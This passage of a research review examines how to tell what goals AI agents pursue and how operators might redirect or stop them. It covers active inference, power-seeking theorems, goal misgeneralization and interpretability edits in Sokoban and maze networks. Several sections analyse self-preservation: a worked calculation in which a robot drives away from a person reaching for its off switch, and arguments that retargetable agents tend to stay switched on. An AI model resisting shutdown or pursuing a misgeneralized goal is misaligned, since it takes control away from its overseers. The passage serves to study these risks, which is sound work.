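Reading an agent's preference is not enough to predict what it will do. Torresan and colleagues placed simulated agents in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and gave them a preference for the bottom right corner. The agents had to learn where each move would take them, and they considered 256 four-move plans, only six of which reached the goal. The study used ten agents of each kind and gave each one 200 attempts.

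Some agents had a "hard" preference, which put nearly all the probability on one square, and others had a "soft" preference, which also gave some to nearby squares. Half of each group also had intermediate goals, in the form of a preferred square for every step. With hard preferences and intermediate goals, all ten agents succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with only a final goal learned more slowly, and their success dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt. They recovered but still failed often for the rest of the experiment, with at least six in ten reaching the corner on most attempts.

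Torresan and colleagues trace the failures to plans that the agents had rarely tried. An invented example with nine squares shows how this can happen. The preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each other square 0.01. A step that lands on a particular wrong square with probability 0.92 has a risk of 4.1. A step that is equally likely to land on any square has a risk of 1.9, because a flat distribution is closer to the preference than a peak in the wrong place. Over four steps, a familiar plan that passes through three other squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of about 12.3, while a plan the agent knows nothing about has 7.6.

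Other terms in the agents' calculations partly corrected for this. The agents also avoided most of the mistakes by choosing the move with the most support across all plans instead of following the single best plan. But someone who knew only the preference could not have predicted the wrong turns, which depended on what each agent had not yet learned. The agents with only a final goal did learn more about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might help them if someone blocked a path, but did not test it.

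### The dark room

In a published dialogue, the information theorist Chris Thornton asked Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark why, if animals act to minimize surprise, they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston answered that surprise depends on the animal's model. A dark room offers little variety, but an animal that expects light, food and company will find it very surprising and leave.

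The docking robot illustrates this, since a dock is about as monotonous as a dark room. If the robot's preference for being docked is 0.9, staying there permanently has a risk of only 0.105. If the preference is 0.1, the risk is 2.30, and the robot has good reason to leave. Friston adds that darkness does suit some animals, such as those that live in caves.

This answers the objection in its simplest form, but Thornton also complained that the theory rules out almost nothing if the theorist may give an animal whatever expectations fit its behavior. Friston largely accepts this. He compares the principle to natural selection and says that it describes the systems that exist but is not a recipe for life. Clark, who is sympathetic to the theory, still worries that the story is "a little bit too accommodating".

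Thornton's complaint matters for control because an operator who knows that a machine minimizes free energy can predict almost nothing about what it will do until someone specifies the preference. Torresan and colleagues likewise say that minimizing free energy alone does not produce goal-directed behavior.

Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection by pointing out that people ride rollercoasters and sometimes seek surprise for its own sake. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimizes prediction error over the long term will explore, because exploring teaches it about its surroundings. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that animals predict good outcomes for themselves and act to bring them about. But *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which defends the free-energy approach, objects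 that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in this sense, so the word adds nothing to the fact that agents differ in what they expect.

### Can a desire be a prediction?

A related dispute is whether brains have desires or only predictions. Van de Cruys and colleagues write that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry.

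Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, think this leaves too much unexplained. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire is a reason to change the world to fit it. One state cannot easily do both. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent that the hand is not there yet and also that it should be. Predictive processing theorists usually explain this by precision, the weight the brain gives a prediction compared with the evidence against it. With enough weight, the prediction persists until the hand arrives. But more weight on the prediction means less on the evidence, yet Yon and colleagues point out that people watch their hands and correct a reach as they make it. They also mention addiction, in which people can feel compelled to take a substance they expect not to enjoy.

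The robot with the dark light had the same problem. Its strong expectation of being docked was meant to send it to the dock, but also led it to infer that it had probably arrived.

Several researchers have tried to reconcile active inference with the concept of desire. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that the theory is compatible with ordinary talk of beliefs and desires, even though its equations contain no term named "desire". Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, look for desire in certain "first priors" that the brain ranks above its other predictions. By contrast, Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary.

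The question about brains is still open. It is easier to answer for an artificial agent that uses the expected free energy formula, because we can read its program. Evidence changes Q but, in most designs, not C. This is the division Yon and colleagues asked for, whatever the agent's designers call the two parts.

### Safety claims, and who makes them

Advocates of active inference also recommend it as a safer way to build AI. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) proposes systems with an explicit model, arranged in levels, that people can inspect. Such a system would also model its own decisions, so it could report which factors led to a choice. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2024), Friston and colleagues put curiosity, in the sense of reducing uncertainty, at the center of their plans for AI that works alongside people.

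Some advocates of active inference have a commercial interest in it. Friston's affiliations in *Control flow in active inference systems* (Fields, Fabrocini and colleagues, 2023) include the research laboratory of VERSES, a company that sells software based on active inference. VERSES also paid to make the 2023 paper on explainable AI, which Friston co-wrote, free to read. These ties don't justify dismissing the arguments, but they are a reason to want tests by people without a financial stake.

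The claim about readability is convincing for small models. The docking robot's beliefs, preferences and expected consequences are short lists of labeled numbers. The claim is weaker for larger models. Torresan and colleagues mention that larger applications often rely on deep learning and treat the reward from an existing task as one of the agent's observations. A person can still read that the agent prefers high reward, but can learn little from this about what the agent will do to get it.

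An agent's explanations of its decisions need separate evidence, because its model of those decisions could be wrong. An operator could check an explanation by changing a factor the agent had named and seeing whether the decision changed. The 2023 paper proposes a design but reports no such experiment.

The ambiguity term makes an agent somewhat cautious, since it leads the agent to avoid places where its sensors are unreliable. But many versions of the formula also subtract the information the agent expects to gain about how the world works. This makes the agent curious, which could help or harm. Suppose opening an unfamiliar valve has a risk of 0.60 and an expected information gain of 0.69, while docking has a risk of 0.04 and teaches the robot nothing. The valve's total is −0.09, lower than docking's 0.04, so the robot opens the valve. The formula doesn't distinguish a water valve from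 a gas valve unless the designer included gas in the preferences or the model.

### Changing its mind and switching it off

In principle, such an agent is as easy to retarget as Shakey, because an operator can replace C and leave the rest of the model alone. But this works only if the agent has learned enough to reach the new goal. In the grid experiment, the agents with intermediate goals learned one route and little about the rest of the grid, so they might have done badly if the goal had moved to another corner, though this wasn't tested. Torresan and colleagues also found that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how to specify a preference, so tests of changing one partway through a task are probably even rarer.

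Stopping the agent could be harder. The table can describe this case if "running" replaces "docked" in the first row. Action A is then to drive away from a person reaching for the off switch, which leaves the robot running with probability 0.8, and action B is to stay put, which leaves it running with probability 0.3. With a preference of 0.9 for running, the robot drives away. Lowering the preference to 0.1 makes it stay, but would also give it a reason to switch itself off when nobody wants that. The designer would need a preference that depends on what the person has asked for.

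This result was calculated from the formula, not observed in an experiment. It applies only to an agent whose model includes the switch and what happens after someone presses it. Enactivists would add that the robot has nothing of its own at stake, but that doesn't change the calculation.

### AXIOM and the return of the score

The best-known recent demonstration is *AXIOM* (2025), a game-playing system built by researchers at VERSES. One part divides the screen image into objects and adds a new component when an unfamiliar object appears. Another learns typical motions such as falling, sliding or bouncing. A third learns how objects affect one another, depending on the player's action and the rewards. The system updates all three parts one frame at a time, without the slow repeated training that deep networks need.

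The team tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of simple games that each give a player 10,000 interactions to learn. Within that limit, AXIOM learned to play a range of them well. This is good evidence that a model made of objects and motions can learn quickly, and such a model should be easier to inspect than a large neural network. It is weaker evidence about active inference in general, because the team designed the benchmark and the games suit a model that starts by looking for objects.

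AXIOM also receives the games' rewards as input, so a designer still decides what counts as doing well, and AXIOM learns what leads to it. The benchmark measures how fast a system learns a game. It does not test whether an operator could make the system stop playing or play for a different outcome.

### Are language models active inference agents?

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) concluded that language models, which learn by predicting text, mostly fit the theory of active inference. But the models lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. Kulveit and colleagues expected this loop to close, perhaps soon, and listed possible consequences, including more self-awareness and a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

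In *Generating Meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Friston and others put more weight on the difference between living things and systems trained passively on text. They argued that living things learn their models by acting for a purpose, which connects their concepts to the world in a way that passive training does not.

Since then, language-model agents have become able to act and read the results, which partly closes the loop between action and observation. This doesn't show that they act to make the world more predictable. When a model trains on existing text, its predictions don't change the next word, so training cannot reinforce making words easier to predict. That could change if developers trained a model to predict the results of its own actions, because it could then lower its error by choosing actions with predictable results. This possibility also matters for proposals to make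 AI safe by building systems that only predict.

Language models also have no obvious counterpart to C. When a model writes the next step of a task, the prediction is the action, and the same weights hold both what it has learned about the world and what a helpful assistant would do. An operator can change the instruction in the prompt, but cannot look up the model's preferences as they could the docking robot's. If a language model has goals beyond its instructions, researchers have to search for them inside the network.

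## Theorems and measures: when a system must act as if it had goals

Some mathematical results hold for any system that performs well enough or chooses in a certain way, so we can apply them without searching inside the system. Each result describes a simplified world, and what it implies about control depends on what that world leaves out.

### A theorem with an ambitious title

Ashby, who built the homeostat, also helped make the best-known claim of this kind. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anyone who designs a good regulator, such as one for managing the traffic around an airport, has to model the thing it regulates. They thought the same must be true of the brain.

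Their theorem is much narrower. In their setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

The proof shows that a regulator is not optimal if its responses to the same state can lead to different outcomes, because shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less varied. An optimal regulator may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't reduce the variation any further. The simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to a given state, and Conant and Ashby call the resulting table of states and responses a model.

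For the wind-blown platform that illustrated Ashby's law of requisite variety, the table pairs small pushes with a weak pull and larger ones with a strong pull, which is a very thin model of the wind. A table with the same response in every row would also count as a model. Low entropy doesn't require a good outcome, so a heater that kept a room at a constant 110 degrees would be a perfect regulator. Conant and Ashby noted that a needlessly complex regulator can be just as good without being a model.

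In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that does cover every good regulator, by changing what it means to have a model. In their version, an observer decides what counts as success, then assigns the system beliefs about its surroundings that change consistently as it senses and acts. This can be done for anything that can keep succeeding, even a doorstop, whose one permanent belief is that everything is still in an acceptable state. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's interpretation trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. An operator who knows only that a machine regulates well therefore can't tell how much it represents.

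Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a PI controller can cancel any constant push because the running total of its past errors can also stay constant. But the principle holds in full only for linear systems. Ruffini's own theorem isn't limited to linear systems, but its conclusion is probabilistic. The more a regulator simplifies the world's output, the less likely it is to share only a little information with the world.

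### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

A regulator with one job can work from a short table. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that accept many different goals in *General agents contain world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous. It can refer to anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a list giving the probability of each state that could follow each action in each situation.

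Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, and it always knows which one it is in. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give this agent goals and watch its choices can estimate each probability *p* with an error of at most

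√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof infers the probabilities of events from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it, but we don't know this number. We ask the robot to press a green or red button and then push the door ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, green succeeds with probability 0.35, so a perfectly competent robot presses red. When *r* is 7, green succeeds with probability 0.62, so it presses green. From this switch we can work out that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more pushes would narrow the range.

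The robot has to press a button before it touches the door, so it can't get the answer by trying. Here the theorem conflicts with Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look at a corridor instead of remembering it but can't observe the results of its next ten pushes in advance.

The slogan still holds in two cases. First, Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without containing any recoverable model. Herbert and the robot that followed a flamingo had one job each and reacted from moment to moment, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Toto, by contrast, had a map, and a person could send it to any landmark on it. The second case is a robot that is allowed to practice. If it can try the door before choosing a button, it can start without an estimate and get one from trying.

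Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, and also found simpler questions for agents that don't. We could ask the robot to make the door either open three times in a row (probability 0.34) or stay shut once (0.30), with a different button for each. It would choose the three openings. If we asked for four openings instead (0.24), it would choose to have the door stay shut once. From these two choices alone, we could tell that *p* is between 0.68 and 0.72.

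Cifuentes also covers worlds that the agent can't fully see, but the result is odd because the goals used in the proof have no deadline. Once the agent has pressed a button, its best strategy is to wander at random, and it may succeed without knowing it. Cifuentes warns that adding a time penalty might make the result false.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents they had trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, although a household robot faces far more than 20 states. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover a robot that can do something irreversible, such as breaking a vase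 or falling down stairs it can't climb.

Richens and colleagues suggest that operators might use a recovered model to check an agent's plans. But the theorem shows only that the information in the model can be found in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also covers agents that take a goal as input, as Shakey did, but not machines without such an input.

### Three cents for a glass of juice

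According to a classic argument, any sufficiently capable machine must act as if it had a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Suppose a machine prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with juice, pays a cent for coffee, another for tea, and a third for juice. It now has juice again but three cents less, and the same preferences would lead it to repeat the trades.

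A machine needs a consistent ranking to avoid being exploited this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between gambles fit a utility function if they meet four conditions. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two gambles, its ranking has no cycles, no outcome is infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change which of them it prefers. Such an agent always picks the gamble with the highest average utility. People who worry about superintelligence have concluded that a superintelligent machine would maximize something, because otherwise humans could exploit it.

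Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes one such function, which assigns 1 to the exact history the behavior produces and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect maximizer, and so is the machine with the juice, if it values going around in circles and paying for it.

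The argument therefore has content only if somebody limits what the utility function can be about. If it can be about only drinks and money, the machine is making a mistake. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks that such limits come from what humans consider relevant, and that it would be more honest to talk about goals directly. Others ask whether a goal explains a system's behavior better than a mechanism does. The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that compares the two kinds of explanation for movements in toy worlds. The method classed running in circles as mechanical and heading straight for a particular zone as goal-directed.

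Shah expects a machine with an explicit utility function to usually be goal-directed, because a function must be fairly simple for someone to program it. For machines without one, coherence gives no reason to expect that they will or won't be goal-directed.

### Staying switched on

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made a more worrying argument, that very different final goals favor the same means, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping the goal unchanged. This is called instrumental convergence, and Hinton's warning about subgoals is a version of it. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the argument requires much less than a clever planner.

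Suppose a robot can end up switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden, and can reach the last two only if it stays on. We assign 1, 2 and 3 points to the three outcomes, which we can do in six ways. The table counts the assignments under which different robots are more likely to stay on or to end up off:

| How the robot chooses | More likely on | More likely off | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
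| Outcome with the most points | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Outcome with the fewest points | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random, in proportion to points | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always off | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The first three robots have little in common, and the second gets as few points as possible, but all three change their choices when the points are moved. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision process retargetable if, whenever it favors one set of outcomes, somebody can rearrange its settings so that it favors another set instead. If there are *n* separate ways to do this, the settings that favor the second set outnumber those that favor the first by at least *n* to 1. Here *n* is 2, because somebody can rearrange an assignment of points that favors "off" to favor either the kitchen or the garden.

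This creates a problem for control because an operator wants a machine that goes somewhere else when the instruction changes, which is almost exactly the property the theorem uses. Rewriting a list of points can't redirect a marble, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The robot in the last row is perfectly safe around its off switch, but it is useless.

The theorem is about the number of settings, but operators don't choose settings at random. They can pick one under which shutting down is best, provided they can still change the setting when the time comes. The theorem also applies only if the machine's decision process can affect whether it stays on. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that requires a lot of exploration. If a learner is too weak to leave the first room, no reward in a later room can get it to go there. Shakey was easy to retarget among boxes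 and doors, but none of its planned actions protected its power supply.

Leaving the goal out of the finished machine doesn't avoid the problem, because the retargetable process can be the training. Nolfi's breeding procedure, for example, would have produced different robots if the score had been different. If a training procedure responds to its reward in the way the theorem requires, most rewards will lead to machines that keep their options open. Whether real training responds that way has to be tested experimentally. Turner has distanced himself from an earlier theorem about perfectly optimal agents, since training needn't produce them, but he still stands by the result on retargetability.

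### Scoring a mouse

Any measure of goal-directedness based on behavior has to get around Shah's objection. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with a goal if doing so helps us predict it. The paper's score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts the system's choices than pure chance does.

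To compute it, a researcher first chooses which decisions to examine and a utility function over some outcome. For each level of success, the researcher finds the most random behavior that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the system. The behavior *q* that best predicts the real choices gives the score. For a single decision between *k* options:

MEG = max over *q* of the average of [ln q(choice) − ln(1/k)]

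Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 90 percent of the time. The best prediction is then a *q* of 0.9 for moving towards the cheese. Its average is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, while a coin-flip prediction gets ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Other mice score as follows:

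| Moves towards the cheese | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

The mouse in the last row scores well because it avoids cheese as reliably as the second mouse finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and mention that one could add a minus sign.

The best possible behavior scores higher when the goal is harder to reach. In a small simulated world with a cliff and wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four. The best possible behavior then scored lower, because more ways of behaving reached the target, so reaching it was weaker evidence of aiming for it.

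A marble released at random on the left or right of a bowl also rolls to the bottom every time, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The measurements would show a difference between the two only if they included a case such as a ridge across the bowl. MEG describes the situations in the data, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can change when the situation changes.

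The score depends just as much on which outcome the researcher chooses. If the utility function can be about the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the top score, which is Shah's objection again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. If the researcher leaves out the outcome the system is directed at, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing MEG also requires trying out other behaviors in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated grid but could be dangerous in a power station.

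### A stone, a black hole and two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. In one of its examples, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its best possible behavior is the same as random behavior, and one might worry that the measure would count it as wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example. They object that in a similar case with no cheese, 0 is also the highest score available. This is true but doesn't undermine the measure, because a score of 0 means only that the behavior provides no evidence of the goal.

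They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's moves do have effects here, so Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how one sets up the model. If both moves are equally good, every behavior is equally successful, the most random of them is a coin flip, and the score is 0. If the mouse gets credit for arriving sooner, the moves may differ in value and the score can be higher. The definition gives an answer for each setup, but the objection still holds in that a person has to choose the setup.

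Identifying exactly which goal a system has is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Offering it a different piece or feeding it beforehand would separate some of these possibilities, but there will always be more. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows how easily means can be mistaken for ends. If a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high on goal-directedness toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. A robot that can deliver coffee only by staying on could thus look at least as committed to staying on as to delivering the coffee. Whether staying on is a means or an end may not matter much to someone trying to switch it off.

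Nobody has a good way yet to handle two mice that each react to what the other will do. Causation then runs in a circle, and the game theory methods that can handle this need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations. They also doubt that goals can be found inside systems, because their classifiers could not identify which of two tasks a small network had learned from its raw weights, even with up to 1,000 networks. Since this test used only weights, it is weak evidence against methods that read a network's activity while it runs.

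### The same behavior from different beliefs

A system's behavior depends on both its goal and its model of the world. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives behavior from a goal and a world model, while their method derives the world model from a goal and behavior. Someone who sees only the behavior may know neither the goal nor the world model.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt study how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can predict its behavior in a new one. Assuming that a world model guides the agent's behavior, they derive bounds on what it might do in the new environment. Behavioral data alone can't always narrow these bounds to a single prediction.

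For example, suppose a robot closes the windows whenever the barometer falls. It may have learned that low pressure comes before rain, or that a low needle brings rain. Either belief would keep the carpets dry on ordinary days, so years of records from those days would not show which one the robot had learned. But if the robot saw a child push the needle down, it would leave the windows open if it had learned the first and close them if it had learned the second.

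Goals have the same problem. Richens and colleagues note that researchers can fully determine a reward from optimal behavior only by observing that behavior in several environments. Moving the outcome or making it less valuable helps because each change creates a new environment in which different goals can lead to different actions. But the operator has to think of the right change and be able to make it safely. Few operators could rehearse the most important situation, in which a capable system has a real opportunity to prevent its own shutdown.

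## Looking inside trained networks: experiments on goals nobody wrote

A system's ordinary behavior may fit several goals, so some researchers look inside trained networks for the one that guides it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explained how a network might come to contain a goal. Training searches for weights that make a network score well. The finished network usually does no searching itself. An image classifier, for example, just turns pixels into a label. But training could also produce a network that runs its own search, comparing possible actions by how well they lead to some outcome.

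Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer. They call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches for ways to meet an objective of its own. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the one the network's designers trained it for. In an unfamiliar situation, a network that has only learned good habits will probably do something useless, but a mesa-optimizer could find an effective new way to reach the wrong outcome.

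Researchers who look inside a network may find that its activity contains readable information about an outcome, that the network uses this information to choose its actions, or that editing the information makes the network pursue a different outcome, as in the internal-edit test. The first finding is easy to mistake for the others, but information can be readable without affecting what the network does, just as changing the destination board on a bus doesn't change where the bus goes.

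### Reading a plan in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from 250 million moves. It was model-free, meaning it was trained by reward without a planner or a model of what each push would do. Yet networks of this design solve more puzzles when given extra time before moving, as a planner might.

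The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates these numbers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues recorded 3,000 games and noted the direction in which a box next left each square, if one ever did. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict that direction from the 32 numbers for the square. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that received the picture of the board, so the network had computed information about its future moves that the picture did not show directly.

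The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps. In some puzzles, the network first laid out a blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one.

To find out whether the agent used these paths, the researchers edited them. As a small example, suppose a square has just two numbers, (0.2, 1), and the probe's weights are (−1, 1) for "left" and (1, −1) for "right". Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives scores of 0.8 for left and −0.8 for right, so the probe outputs "left". Adding the weights for "right" to the square's numbers changes them to (1.2, 0). The scores become −1.2 for left and 1.2 for right, so the probe now outputs "right".

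Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk either a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the first square of the long route the right way. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a comparison, they also added random numbers of about the same size. The success rates, in percent, were:

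| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the paths the probe reads. Random edits also worked fairly often, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the short route, but the difference in success rates is large. The edits changed the agent's plan, but the boxes still ended up on the same targets.

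### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design and read its plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board, and 59 of them stored paths. One, for example, was active on squares from which the agent would push a box to the right. When they erased what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

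The network builds a plan in several steps. Some of its weights first create short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets. Others extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it, so a different path can replace it. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

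Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to change the network directly, without training it further. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They also found similar mechanisms in four other networks trained separately.

The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. This seems right in a modest sense, because the network builds and rejects routes before it moves. Its objective is harder to identify. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, which favored short routes, but the path channels do not record length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that one connects first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one. Speed is therefore at most an implicit goal. The positions of the targets are readable, but the rule that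 boxes belong on them is built into the weights that start paths at the targets, so an operator could not replace it as easily as Shakey's operator replaced a formula.

The network's design also makes a stored path easy to recognize, because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

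### A map the researchers helped to make

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), model-free agents searched for food and water in a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. They could see only the nearest 9 by 11 squares. Food patches ran out as the agents ate from them, and predators chased the agents. The reward depended on keeping health, food, water and energy above half. After exploring a new arena, the agents returned to food patches by direct routes and tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators.

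Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave agents' recurrent networks extra training in predicting their own current position. A simple decoder could then use a network's 512 units to estimate, better than chance, where the agent had been or would be up to 50 to 100 steps away. This possible sign of planning depended on the extra training. Without that training, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas.

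So the extra training probably created the map that the decoder read. The map may still have helped the agents find their way, which would explain why performance dropped without it. The map is weaker evidence that they planned a hundred steps ahead, because an agent's current position alone gives some information about its later positions. For example, an agent at the eastern wall can't go any further east.

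### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and carried on to the end, still avoiding the enemies. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

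The reward was correct, because the agent got it only for the coin. But in training, "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place, so both goals earned the same reward. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When the experimenters reversed this, it sought out keys it would never need.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, a part of the CoinRun system that estimates how much reward is coming and helps train the part that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin in view. These estimates did not control the finished agent, so reading them could mislead someone about its goal. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there.

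Langosco and colleagues point out that these experiments do not show learned optimization, since an agent could run to the right out of habit. The experiments do show that more varied training can help. Putting the coin in a random place in only 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also found them elsewhere. But a designer has to think of moving the coin to use this remedy.

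### A mouse with two goals

Langosco's group also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one trained only on mazes with the cheese in the five-by-five area of squares at the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Using three distances measured in each maze, the researchers correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4 percent of cases. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 percent.

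About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. They then copied these channels' activity from one maze into another. When the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11 percent, so the channels must also carry other information.

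Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this point in the network was often enough to send the mouse to a new place, even past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top right. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing all 11 channels raised the average probability of a correct step from 0.647 to 0.695. At that rate, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is only about 2.6 percent, although the mouse can turn back after a wrong one. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

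Another edit used the difference between the network's activity with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the corner strengthened the mouse's pull towards the corner when added but did not weaken it when subtracted. An operator might wrongly assume that an edit that works in one direction also works in reverse.

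### Predicting a goal from training

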